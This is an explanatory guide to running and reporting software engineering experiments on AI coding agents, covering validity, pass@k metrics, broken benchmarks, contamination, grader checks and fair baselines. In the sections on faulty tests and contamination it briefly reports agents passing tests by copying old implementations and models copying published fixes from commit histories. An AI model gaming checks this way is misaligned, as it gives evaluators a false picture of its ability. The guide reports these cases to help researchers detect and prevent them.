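# Software engineering experiments on AI tools: how to design, report and replicate them

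## What these experiments are and where the guidance comes from

Empirical software engineering is the branch of computing research that collects data on how people build software and how well their tools serve them. Researchers time programmers, count defects and run tools against sets of known bugs. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of their experiments has concerned artificial intelligence. These experiments test whether a model can write a correct function from a description, whether an AI tool repairs more bugs than an older program, or whether programmers finish sooner with an assistant. Guidance on running experiments in this field is older than the models, and most of it still applies. But unlike a typical compiler, an AI tool may give different outputs for the same input, and it may change without anyone installing a new version. Since 2024, researchers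 have been writing rules to deal with these differences.

In a typical experiment, a team wants to know whether adding a planning step to its coding agent, a program that uses a model to work through programming tasks in many steps, raises the agent's pass rate on a fixed set of 500 tasks. Suppose the old version solves 255 tasks and the version with the planning step solves 270. Whether the planning step is an improvement depends on what else differed between the two versions, how much the count varies between runs of the same version, whether the 500 tasks resemble real work, and what counts as solving a task.

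### Models, agents and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text and code that generates its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token it knows. A sampling procedure then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

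*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and by convention a temperature of 0 means "always pick the most probable token". Even at 0, two identical requests can return different text because of small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic.

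A coding agent consists of a model and a harness (some papers say "scaffold"), the program that controls what input the model gets, which tools it can call and when it stops. The harness sends the model a task, and the model returns a command, such as a search through the project's files. The harness executes the command and sends back the result. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the budget runs out. An agent's score therefore reflects the model and the harness together.

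Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers. Researchers access it over the internet through an API (a programming interface). An open-weight model has publicly available weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with the hardware can run the same version.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, has 2,294 tasks drawn from Python projects on GitHub and uses automatic tests to check whether a proposed code change works. A run is one attempt by one configuration at every task in the set, under fixed settings.

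### Two kinds of experiment

Durham University's *Glossary* of empirical software engineering defines an experiment as a study in which researchers deliberately control an intervention to observe its effects. In experiments on AI tools, researchers usually apply the intervention to a system or a group of people.

To compare systems, as in the planning question, researchers give each one the same tasks and score the results in the same way. Such experiments are easy to repeat. If an agent stores nothing between attempts, both versions can try all 500 tasks without the first attempt affecting the second.

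When researchers study developers, either some participants work with the tool and others without it, or each participant works both ways on different tasks. Durham University calls these designs between-subject and within-subject. Developers differ greatly in skill. They also get tired and learn from one task to the next, so giving someone the same bug twice does not produce a clean second measurement. Random assignment helps with the differences in skill by spreading skilled and unskilled developers across both conditions. A study that compares groups without random assignment is a quasi-experiment.

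A pass rate measures how often an agent succeeds alone, not whether a programmer who has to read, correct and merge the agent's code saves time overall. ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has *The General Standard* for every study that collects and analyses data, and separate standards for benchmarking and for experiments with human participants. For benchmarking, ACM SIGSOFT expects researchers to let configurations "compete on their merits without artificial limitations". For experiments with people, it expects formal hypotheses, a reason for the sample size, and either random assignment or a compelling reason for not using it.

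### Treatment, control and validity

The treatment is what the researchers deliberately introduce, here the planning step. The control is the same agent with the same model, tasks and limits, but without the planning step. "Baseline" is a looser word for any system that researchers compare a new one against. Last year's agent can serve as a baseline for this year's, but it makes a poor control because the two will differ in many ways besides the planning step.

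A confounder is a difference between the conditions, other than the treatment, that could explain the result. Durham University's example is participants' prior experience. If the developers who volunteer to use an assistant already know the codebase, their finishing faster is weak evidence that the assistant helped. A less obvious confounder in the planning experiment is computation. Writing a plan takes extra calls to the model, so the new version may just be using more computation on each task. A fairer control would get the same extra computation but no plan. Medical researchers guard against a related problem, participants' expectations, by blinding, which means hiding from participants which treatment they have. Developers can see whether the assistant is switched on, but the person who marks the finished code need not know, and software engineering researchers do sometimes mark blind.

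Researchers sort the ways in which a study can be wrong under the heading of validity. Three kinds matter throughout:

- Internal validity is the degree to which the treatment, and nothing else, caused the difference. A study compares two models at fixing bugs from public projects, and the training text of one model included the fixes. Its higher score may come from memory.
- External validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the study. A planning step that helps on 500 Python bug reports may do nothing for firmware written in C, or for the same harness with another model in it.
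- Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. A team reports its pass rate as "code quality", though a change can pass every test and still be insecure or unreadable.

The scheme comes from social science, where Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley set out its first version in 1963. Software engineers usually add either conclusion validity (whether the statistics support the inference) or reliability (whether repeating the procedure would give the same result). Either would cover the possibility that the difference between 270 and 255 is due to chance.

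Researchers often apply these categories badly. *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards* (2018), an essay on behavioural research in software engineering, says they had become "a quick fix at the end of papers". For experiments with people, ACM SIGSOFT also counts listing threats without linking them to the results as a fault. A statement like "We ran each version once, so a gap of 15 tasks may be chance" helps readers judge how much to trust the result, while "Non-determinism may affect our findings" could appear in any paper.

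### From general guidelines to guidelines for language models

In 2000 Claes Wohlin and five co-authors published the first edition of their textbook *Experimentation in Software Engineering*, and a new edition came out in 2024. Many researchers and reviewers took their categories of validity from it. In 2002 Barbara Kitchenham and six co-authors published *Preliminary Guidelines for Empirical Research in Software Engineering*. They drew on guidelines for medical researchers and on their own experience of doing and reviewing studies.

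Reviewers could ignore both works, and they disagreed about what a good study was. To try to settle the disagreement, the ACM SIGSOFT task force on paper and peer review quality, with Paul Ralph as editor, released a first set of *Empirical Standards* in October 2020 (ACM SIGSOFT, 2020). Each standard is a short document that sets out what the community expects of one kind of study, as the CONSORT statement, on which the standards were modelled, does for clinical trials in medicine. The task force attributes many of the faults of peer review to reviewers who invent their own criteria, so that authors learn the rules only after submitting. Each standard divides its criteria into essential, desirable and extraordinary, and most also list criticisms that reviewers should not make. For example, reviewers should not reject a study because it repeats earlier work or because its result was negative.

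By 2024, the guidance still did not cover large language models (LLMs). In *Breaking the Silence*, Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2024) named closed-source models, possible leakage of test material into training data, and irreproducible findings as the main threats to research that relies on LLMs. They advised model providers as well as researchers.

Later that year, in *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs*, Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2024) proposed six guidelines as a starting point, after a discussion among methodologists at the annual meeting of the International Software Engineering Research Network. The guidelines were to declare the use of an LLM, give the model version and date, give its configuration, publish the prompts, compare with an open model and have people check the output. None of the six covered repeated runs or the choice of a metric.

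### The community guidelines

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) expanded the position paper in August 2025, drawing partly on a second discussion session at a symposium in Copenhagen. The 2025 version listed 20 authors, among them Wagner and Ralph, and after revisions that ran into 2026 there are 22. The guidelines' authority comes from agreement among experienced people, who relied on their collective expertise and did not test whether studies that follow the guidelines hold up better than studies that do not.

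Baltes and colleagues divide the field into seven study types, because a requirement that suits one may make no sense for another. In four of them, an LLM does part of the researchers' work by labelling data (annotator), rating the quality of code or documents (judge), summarising material (synthesis) or standing in for human participants (subject). In the other three, which concern tools for software engineers, researchers observe how engineers use LLMs, build a new tool around an LLM, or benchmark LLMs on programming tasks. The planning experiment is a new-tool study that uses a benchmarking method.

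Eight guidelines follow. Researchers should

1. declare that the study used an LLM, and for what;
2. report the model's version, configuration and any customisation;
3. describe the system around the model, including its prompts;
4. share session traces, the logs of what went into the model, what came out and which tools it called;
5. use suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics;
6. include an open model as a baseline;
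7. validate the model's output against human judgment;
8. report limitations, and what they did to reduce them.

The items on traces, on benchmarks and metrics, and on limitations are new since the 2024 list, and version and configuration are now a single item.

Each guideline separates requirements, marked "must", from recommendations, marked "should". A "must" applies to anyone who claims to follow the guidelines. Researchers may set aside a "should" for a good reason, but are expected to justify this briefly if it could weaken the study. The requirements mostly concern reporting, and the recommendations mostly concern how the study is run. Researchers must state the exact model version and the date of the study, publish their prompts and justify their metrics. They should repeat their runs, apply a proper statistical test when they compare tools, and add an open model. Some items depend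 on the type of study. Providing full logs is a "should" for most studies but a "must" for studies of how engineers use LLMs, unless the logs would expose participants or confidential material.

A team could therefore run each version of its agent once, report 270 against 255, disclose everything, admit under limitations that chance might explain the gap, and satisfy every "must" in the LLM guidelines. The same paper would probably fall short of ACM SIGSOFT's benchmarking standard, which makes sufficient repetition an essential attribute unless earlier work has shown that a single run is enough. Baltes and colleagues hold that the earlier guidance still applies, so the standard's stricter requirement stands. A paper's statement that it followed the LLM guidelines is therefore weak evidence that a difference is real, and strong evidence only that a reader can find out how the team got it.

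Reviewers should judge whether a study's authors made "reasonable efforts" towards reproducibility, an idea the guidelines take from the SIGSOFT standards. They should not accept a study whose authors made no such effort, or reject one for missing an impossible goal. Suppose the planning step runs inside a commercial agent whose vendor keeps its internal prompts secret. Reviewers can't fairly demand those prompts, but they can demand the tool's version, the dates of use and a plain statement of what stayed hidden. If these are missing, the usual remedy is a minor revision. Other cases are less clear. Ten runs of 500 tasks cost about ten times as much as one, and the guidelines don't set a number of runs, so two reviewers can disagree in good faith over whether three runs were a reasonable effort for a small laboratory. Reviewers therefore still use some of the private judgment that the SIGSOFT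 standards were meant to remove.

The ACM calls a repeated study a reproduction if a different team gets the result again with the original authors' materials, and a replication if that team uses its own. A laboratory that downloads the planning agent and runs the authors' scripts is attempting a reproduction, while one that reads the paper, writes its own planning step and collects its own tasks is attempting a replication. The ACM swapped the two words in 2020, so older papers may use them the other way round. The distinction is less clear with LLMs, since a team may have every script but face a hosted model that has changed in the meantime. For that reason, Baltes and colleagues treat the two words as interchangeable.

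The guidelines are available as a preprint and on a public website, and their authors are still amending them. The organisers of ESEIW (2026), a week of meetings on empirical software engineering, scheduled a half-day tutorial on the guidelines in Munich in October 2026. They planned practice with a checklist and invited participants to bring gaps and ambiguities from their own research. Because the guidelines change, a paper that claims to follow them has to name the version it followed, as it does for the model.

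## Deciding what to measure

Before a team can test whether a planning step "helps", it has to define the word. Helping could mean more bugs fixed, cleaner code or a smaller bill, and the step might improve one of these while making another worse. The team has to choose a measure before the first run, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever one improved.

### From a vague question to a testable one

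Suppose the team wants to measure how well an agent repairs reported bugs in existing projects without human help. Baltes and colleagues recommend an operational definition, which states what does and does not count as the quality being measured. The team might write that a repair succeeds if the agent, given only the bug report and the project's code, produces a change that removes the reported fault and breaks nothing that worked before. This definition excludes readability and cost.

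The team then uses the pass rate as its measure, counting a task as solved if all the project's tests pass after the agent's change. An obvious source for its 500 tasks is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI published in August 2024 after software engineers had screened out faulty tasks. Construct validity depends on how closely passing the tests matches removing the fault, which is what the definition requires.

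The team also needs to decide the smallest difference worth detecting, based on costs. If writing a plan adds a fifth to the cost of each task, the team may decide that a gain below three percentage points, or 15 tasks in 500, would not justify it. The team needs to make this decision before seeing the results, because otherwise it can call whatever gap it finds important. Detecting a smaller difference takes more data.

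Last, the team decides and writes down in advance its main measure, the number of runs, the statistical test and how it will treat awkward cases. Suppose the planning version runs out of time on 20 tasks. If the team counts them as failures, the score is 270 out of 500, or 54%. If it drops them as technical faults, the score is 270 out of 480, or 56%, and the lead over the control's 51% grows from three points to more than five. Extra measures also give the team more chances to find a favourable result. With five unrelated measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a useless planning step has a 23% chance of looking good on at least one. The team can still explore its data afterwards, provided it labels the findings as exploratory.

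The testable question is now whether the planning step raises the share of these 500 tasks that the agent solves in a single attempt, with the model, tools and limits held fixed. The experiment needs to be large enough to detect a rise of three percentage points.

### Justifying the benchmark and the metric

Baltes and colleagues require researchers to explain in the paper why each benchmark and metric suits the study, and to discuss its reliability and validity. A reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, a faulty test might consistently reject correct repairs.

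Researchers need a reason for choosing a metric beyond its use in earlier papers. BLEU, for example, was designed for machine translation and scores a text by the short word sequences it shares with a reference answer. Software engineering researchers adopted it widely for generated code. But a program that has "<" where the reference has "<=" shares nearly every sequence with it and may be wrong, while a correct program written another way scores badly. Later variants also compare program structure or ignore boilerplate, but they still measure resemblance to one answer. Researchers should still report established metrics alongside any new one, so that others can combine results across studies.

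A team justifying its choice of benchmark should also explain how the tasks were selected. SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, a convenience sample that limits external validity. If the team alters the benchmark, for instance by removing tasks that will not install, it should report scores on both versions where it can.

Baltes and colleagues recommend an error analysis after the runs, which means sorting the failures into categories and reporting how common each one is. In the planning experiment, the categories might be a change to the wrong file, a wrong change to the right file, a change that could not be applied, and an exhausted budget. If the planning version does better only because it exhausts its budget less often, a larger budget might work as well as a plan. Reading some of the successes is also worthwhile, because a wrong change that passes never appears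 in a list of failures.

### pass@k and pass^k

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If it makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the estimate of pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is *c*/*n*. Two other measures describe groups of *k* attempts: pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all of them do. For one task the estimates are

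pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Take 4 successes in 10 attempts, with *k* = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten. In 20 of them all three are failures, so pass@3 is 100/120, or 83%. In 4 of them all three are successes, so pass^3 is 4/120, or 3.3%.

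A quicker method treats the chance of success as exactly 40%, which gives 78% for pass@3 (1 − 0.6³) and 6.4% for pass^3 (0.4³). Over many batches of ten attempts, the counting formulas average to the true values, whereas the quicker method tends to underestimate pass@k and overestimate pass^k. A paper therefore has to state which formula it used.

A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the mean of the estimates for the separate tasks, and the overall pass rate is not enough to calculate it. An agent that solves the same 200 of 500 tasks every time and never solves the rest has a pass@1, pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) and pass^3 (three successes in three attempts) of 40%. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt also has a pass@1 of 40%, but its pass@3 is 78% and its pass^3 is 6.4%.

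The choice of measure depends on how people will use the agent. pass@k suits a setting where someone can recognise the good attempt, such as a developer choosing among three suggestions. If nobody can tell which attempt is right, it overstates how useful the agent is. pass^k suits an agent that works unattended, where every failure reaches a customer. The planning agent submits one change per bug, so pass@1 is its main measure. pass^3 is a sensible secondary measure because a plan might make the agent more consistent without raising its average success rate. Measuring the gap between the two requires repeated runs. All of these measures need a yes-or-no verdict on each attempt, so they can't be used for work such as writing comments, where many different answers are acceptable.

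### Tests that give the wrong verdict

An agent can pass a benchmark's tests without doing the task. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studies migrations, in which an agent must move a whole project from one technology to another. Agents could pass the behavioural tests by copying the old implementation. The evaluation of each of the benchmark's 20 tasks therefore starts with an audit of whether the migration happened, followed by the behavioural tests and a further check by independent coding agents.

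For ordinary bug fixes, a common safeguard is test coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Low coverage shows that some code is untested, but high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch bugs. For example, one test on the list 2, 4 can execute every line of a function that averages numbers, yet the function may still crash on an empty list. Adding tests helps, but each new test may also require some detail that a correct solution need not have.

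The opposite fault, a correct change that fails the tests, affected many tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests passed only a particular implementation. One Python task required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out, as when the original developers had fixed three bugs together and the task described only one.

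The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that a strong model found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. Because the audit started from failures, it was not well suited to finding tests that accept wrong changes. In the planning experiment, a task whose tests reject every correct change lowers both scores and makes any real gain look smaller.

### Output format mixed up with ability

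A model can find the right fix and still score zero because it wrote the answer in the wrong format. Many harnesses require a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, and a patch with wrong line numbers may not apply. Baltes and colleagues call this capability confounding, meaning that the score reflects both the ability under study and other abilities the task happens to require. They report that prompt formatting alone can shift performance by up to 40% on benchmarks for translating code between programming languages.

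This problem could affect the planning experiment. If the planning prompt also reminds the model how to lay out a patch, the pass rate may rise because more patches apply. The team can give the control the same reminder and report separately how many answers the scoring program could read. The team could also use a scoring program that repairs small format errors, but then it has to decide which errors are small. If users need a valid patch, producing one is part of the job, and the operational definition should include it.

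### Contamination

A task is contaminated if it or its solution appeared in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce the fix from memory instead of working it out. SWE-bench is at risk of contamination because its tasks come from public projects that many providers use as training data.

OpenAI tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. Each reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the task's wording, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so given only the task's identifier. This is strong evidence that models have memorized some of the benchmark, but it does not show how many points memorization adds to a score.

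Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked for an effect of memorization on scores and found none. They reasoned that if memorization mattered, the best agents would do better on older tasks, but the correlation between a task's year and its solve rate was close to zero (−0.07). The test is weak because every task predates SWE-bench's release in 2023, and even the newest had years to enter the top agents' training data.

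Both versions of the planning agent use the same model, so contamination gives neither an obvious advantage. It still leaves the planning step nothing to improve on tasks that the model solves from memory, and a result from remembered projects may not carry over to new ones. In a comparison of two different models, contamination is a confounder. Every available remedy has a cost:

| Remedy | Limit |
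|---|---|
| Collect tasks dated after the model's training data ends | The next model may train on them, so the collecting never stops |
| Keep the tasks private | Readers must trust the creator, and a hosted model's provider receives every task the team runs |
| Write or generate new tasks | Someone must check that each task is sound |
| Plant a canary string, a unique marker that reveals copied text | It prevents nothing unless model developers filter for it |
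| Rewrite existing tasks | The model may still recognise them |

Real-SWE, a benchmark of private company code, shows how secrecy can limit the number of tasks in a benchmark. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) gives results for eight combinations of model and harness on only ten tasks, with eight attempts per task for each combination, or 640 attempts in all. These results provide a lot of information about those ten tasks but little about company code in general.

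In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) altered the code of existing projects without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or swapping the branches of a condition. They then tested agents on 54 tasks in original and altered form. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 configurations. Such a fall suggests that an agent depends on how the code looks, but this could reflect either memory or confusion, since some of the alterations added decoy code. A small fall would not rule out memory, because the bug reports stayed the same. Tests cannot prove that every rewrite preserved behaviour, though about 43,000 tests in three projects gave the same results before and after.

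Answers can also leak during the experiment. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Anyone running such a benchmark should delete commits made after the task's starting point from the agent's copy of the project.

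### How common these faults are

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, surveyed 572 code benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025. They found that 84.2% ignored test coverage, 64.0% reported only a single run, and 82.5% did not address contamination. The 2026 version of the paper covers 672 benchmarks and gives similar figures of 82.5%, about 66% and 79.8%, respectively. Cao and colleagues counted a precaution as absent if the benchmark's paper did not describe it, so some creators may have taken precautions they did not report.

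The same paper contains HOW2BENCH, a checklist of 55 items for people who build code benchmarks. Four items concern design, 19 construction, 12 evaluation, 10 analysis and 10 release, and each has one of three priority levels. All 49 researchers whom Cao and colleagues surveyed thought a checklist would improve benchmarks, yet more than 40% considered it unimportant to record the hardware and software used in an experiment. The planning team, which is choosing an existing benchmark, can use the construction items to ask where each candidate's tasks came from, whether anyone removed duplicates, and who checked the tests. Like the LLM guidelines, the checklist is based on expert judgment, and Cao and colleagues do not treat it as a rigid standard.

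### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, even though three experts had reviewed each candidate task in 2024. It urged other developers to stop too and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that advice in July after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The faults included tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher estimate, because a task with thin tests is broken but easy to solve. The best models had already scored 80.3%,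 more than the roughly 70% of tasks that weren't broken, so they must have passed some broken tasks through thin tests, lucky guesses or memory.

SWE-bench Verified also no longer separates the best agents. Liu and colleagues analysed 134 submissions to its public leaderboard and found the top two tied at 396 of 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish any of them. No agent in the top thirty had a statistically significant lead over the next one down.

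Companies still publish SWE-bench Verified scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that Anthropic included one in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, with a footnote about memorised problems. Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with an audit trail: what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the creators did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI's audits fall short of this because the company did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so a team can't simply drop the tasks that OpenAI found faulty.

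For the planning experiment, SWE-bench Verified is still usable, with care. An agent that solves 255 tasks has plenty of room to improve, and Liu and colleagues found that 94% of the tasks distinguished between at least some of the 134 submissions. A gain on this benchmark is evidence that the planning step helps this model on well-known Python projects, and the evidence would be much stronger if the gain also appeared on a newer set of tasks. The 54% pass rate is poor evidence of how many real bugs the agent would fix.

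### Checking the grader

A grader can be a test suite, a person, or an LLM that follows a scoring guide. Baltes and colleagues recommend human checks for a new or altered benchmark, and for any quality that no benchmark captures well, such as readability. They see less need for human checks when a benchmark is widely used and others have validated it thoroughly. A widely used benchmark still needs validation, as SWE-bench Verified showed. If an LLM replaces human judgment, researchers must justify the replacement and should compare a sample of the LLM's verdicts with those of human experts.

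In the planning experiment, engineers could read 50 passing changes from each version without knowing which version wrote them. If they judged 10% of the control's passes to be wrong, but 20% of the planning version's, the control's 255 solved tasks would become about 230 and the planning version's 270 would become 216, putting the control ahead. Samples of 50 give only rough percentages, but a shift that large would justify checking more. The engineers should also read some failures to find correct changes that the tests rejected.

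Agreement between graders needs a correction for chance. Suppose an engineer and an LLM each judge 100 changes. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds excellent, but two graders who accept nearly everything will agree often by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, allows for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

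Observed disagreement is 10%. Pairing all 200 verdicts at random would produce disagreement in about 18% of pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45. Krippendorff considers an alpha of 0.8 or more reliable and 0.667 to 0.8 enough for tentative conclusions, and he advises discarding data below that. By this standard, the LLM is not yet fit to grade alone.

Baltes and colleagues describe a way to build a sound human reference. Two or three experts judge a first batch together and write down their decision rules. They then rate further batches independently, calculate agreement, discuss disagreements and revise the rules. Once agreement has stayed above the target for two or three batches, one person can rate the rest alone. The study's paper should report agreement for each round, along with the rules and the scoring guide.

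High agreement among several LLMs can mislead because the models may share a bias, so it cannot replace a comparison with people. But both human and LLM judges shift towards answers with rich formatting or invented references, whether or not the answers are correct. The scoring guide should therefore tie each verdict to something the grader can check in the code.

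## Comparing models and tools on the same tasks

Once the team has a measure and a grader it trusts, it can run the two versions of its agent. In a controlled comparison, the conditions, called arms, differ in only one respect. If the team adds the planning step and moves to a newer model at the same time, the rise from 255 solved tasks to 270 could come from either change, and repeating the runs won't separate their effects.

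Even when two versions of a tool differ only in planning, the team has to say whether both get the same amount of computation, because planning uses extra. A company choosing what to ship may care only whether planning helps, however much computation it uses, but a paper that credits the plan itself with the gain needs to compare the versions at equal computation.

### What to hold fixed

| Same in both arms | How to keep it the same | What goes wrong otherwise |
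|---|---|---|
| Model | Request a dated snapshot, with the same temperature and reasoning settings | The provider points a general name at a newer model between runs |
| Harness | Pin the version and switch off automatic updates | An update changes one arm's tools |
| Prompt and tools | Compare the full text that each arm sends, line by line | The planning prompt also carries a reminder about patch format |
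| Budget | Set the same caps on tokens, steps and time | One arm wins by working longer |
| Machine | Give each task the same processor and memory, with the same number of tasks at once | One arm's tests run out of memory |
| Network | Apply the same restrictions, outside the agent's control | One arm downloads the published fix |
| Scoring | Use one grader version and one rule for crashes and timeouts | The team drops one arm's failures as "technical" |

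Pinning the harness version matters because popular harnesses can change during an experiment. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a count of more than two releases a day for such harnesses, so an arm that starts a week late may run on a different version.

The same settings can put tools under different conditions. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They cut off all network access except to the model. But OpenCode's search tools download a program on first use, so the restriction would have handicapped only that harness. Liu and Han therefore installed the program in advance.

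Liu and Han gave Claude Code a longer time limit than OpenCode on the models they hosted themselves, because each Claude Code step took about twice as long. In one run of 45 tasks, nine OpenCode attempts ran out of time. When they reran OpenCode with the longer limit, the timeouts disappeared and the number of solved tasks changed by one. A team that can't equalise a condition can likewise rerun the disadvantaged arm and report both results.

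*Harness or Model?* (2026) warns that usage logs can count cached tokens (repeated text that providers bill at a discount) twice for some harnesses and once for others. The provider's bill is a safer basis for comparing costs.

### Running the arms side by side

Suppose the team runs the control on Sunday and the planning version on Monday, when the provider's servers are busier. Slow responses could push some of Monday's attempts past the time limit, and the team would wrongly attribute those failures to the planning step. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though the company had not measured the effect.

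The team can fix this by interleaving the arms. It shuffles the 500 tasks and starts both versions on each task at about the same time, choosing at random which goes first. It also spreads the runs over several days. Server changes then affect both arms about equally, which still adds noise but favours neither arm. The team has to stay well under the provider's rate limit, though, or the planning version's extra calls may slow the control.

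Shuffling the tasks also helps when a run stops early. Liu and Han randomized the task order in advance for their most expensive model, and all three harnesses completed 391 tasks of the larger set, which are close to a random sample of it. If the harnesses had run the tasks project by project, the missing ones might all have come from the same few projects.

In some studies, only part of the design avoids the timing problem. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness at three sizes of context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Both configurations used the same code at each size, but Lewis ran the three sizes as separate campaigns, one after another. The comparison between configurations at a given size is therefore more reliable than the trend across sizes, which may partly reflect changes made between campaigns.

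### Equal effort on both sides

The team may have rewritten the planning prompt twenty times before the experiment without ever revising the control's prompt. Some of the 15-task gain would then come from the rewriting. To prevent this, the team can give each arm the same number of trial versions and the same budget, tune both on tasks outside the 500, and freeze them before the comparison starts.

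Putting too little effort into a baseline can change the results more than any treatment does. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal adapter (the code that connects a harness to a benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. Researchers who tested only the minimal adapter would have greatly underestimated the harness.

Before the main experiment, Lewis took the useful step of checking whether the control was weak, running both the control configuration and mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5. The two agreed on 87.6% of outcomes. However, the tuning favored the treatment, because Lewis had set its rules during earlier development that included runs on the same families of benchmark. The gains may therefore shrink on unfamiliar tasks.

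Developers who test every small change face this problem more gradually. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a cheap method in which developers choose a few informative tasks, freeze the tasks, their weights and the random seeds, and run a fresh baseline in the exact harness version that people will use. Over 13 evaluations, Conn's revisions to an agent's instructions cut the cost of an evaluation from $4.18 to $1.75. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but chance could easily explain that. After 13 rounds on the same tasks, the instructions may also be fitted to those tasks, and Conn does not present the result as proof that they would help elsewhere.

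### Baselines and what each one rules out

With the control, the team can determine whether the planning step helped its own agent. The team needs other baselines to judge whether the agent was worth building, or whether the same money would have been better spent elsewhere.

One useful baseline is a conventional tool with no language model, which Baltes and colleagues also recommend where one exists. For bug repair, this could be an older program that tries small edits until the tests pass. For bug finding, it could be a static analyser, which checks code without running it. If the tool does as well as the agent, the task didn't need a language model. Such a tool can't have memorised the benchmark's fixes from training data, and a saved copy will still behave the same way in five years. An open-weight model can also be saved, which gives the LLM side of the comparison some of the same stability.

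A second baseline is the system with the new part removed, which researchers call an ablation. A team that added several parts removes them one at a time, while a team that added only one can use its control as the ablation. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised one model's pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, by revising the harness automatically. They found through ablations that the gain came from the tools, the memory and the code that runs between model and tools, not from the system prompt.

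Removing an agent's parts one at a time can mislead when one part can do another's job. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45 hard ones, changed by at most one. An agent can change files with either part but couldn't fix anything without at least one of them, so these results don't show that the parts are unimportant. When two parts overlap, experimenters should also test removing both together.

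Lewis's study combined three changes in its treatment without ablations, so we can't tell from the results which change produced the effect. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a design closer to what the planning team needs. It varied context management, tools and planning separately inside one lightweight harness on SWE-bench Verified. Capable models did as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools, and cost less.

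The same finding is a reason to run the model in a plain harness as a third baseline. If mini-SWE-agent with the same model solves 270 tasks, the team's own harness has added nothing to the pass rate, with or without planning. This is plausible, since Liu and Han found a difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, averaged over four models on 445 tasks (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

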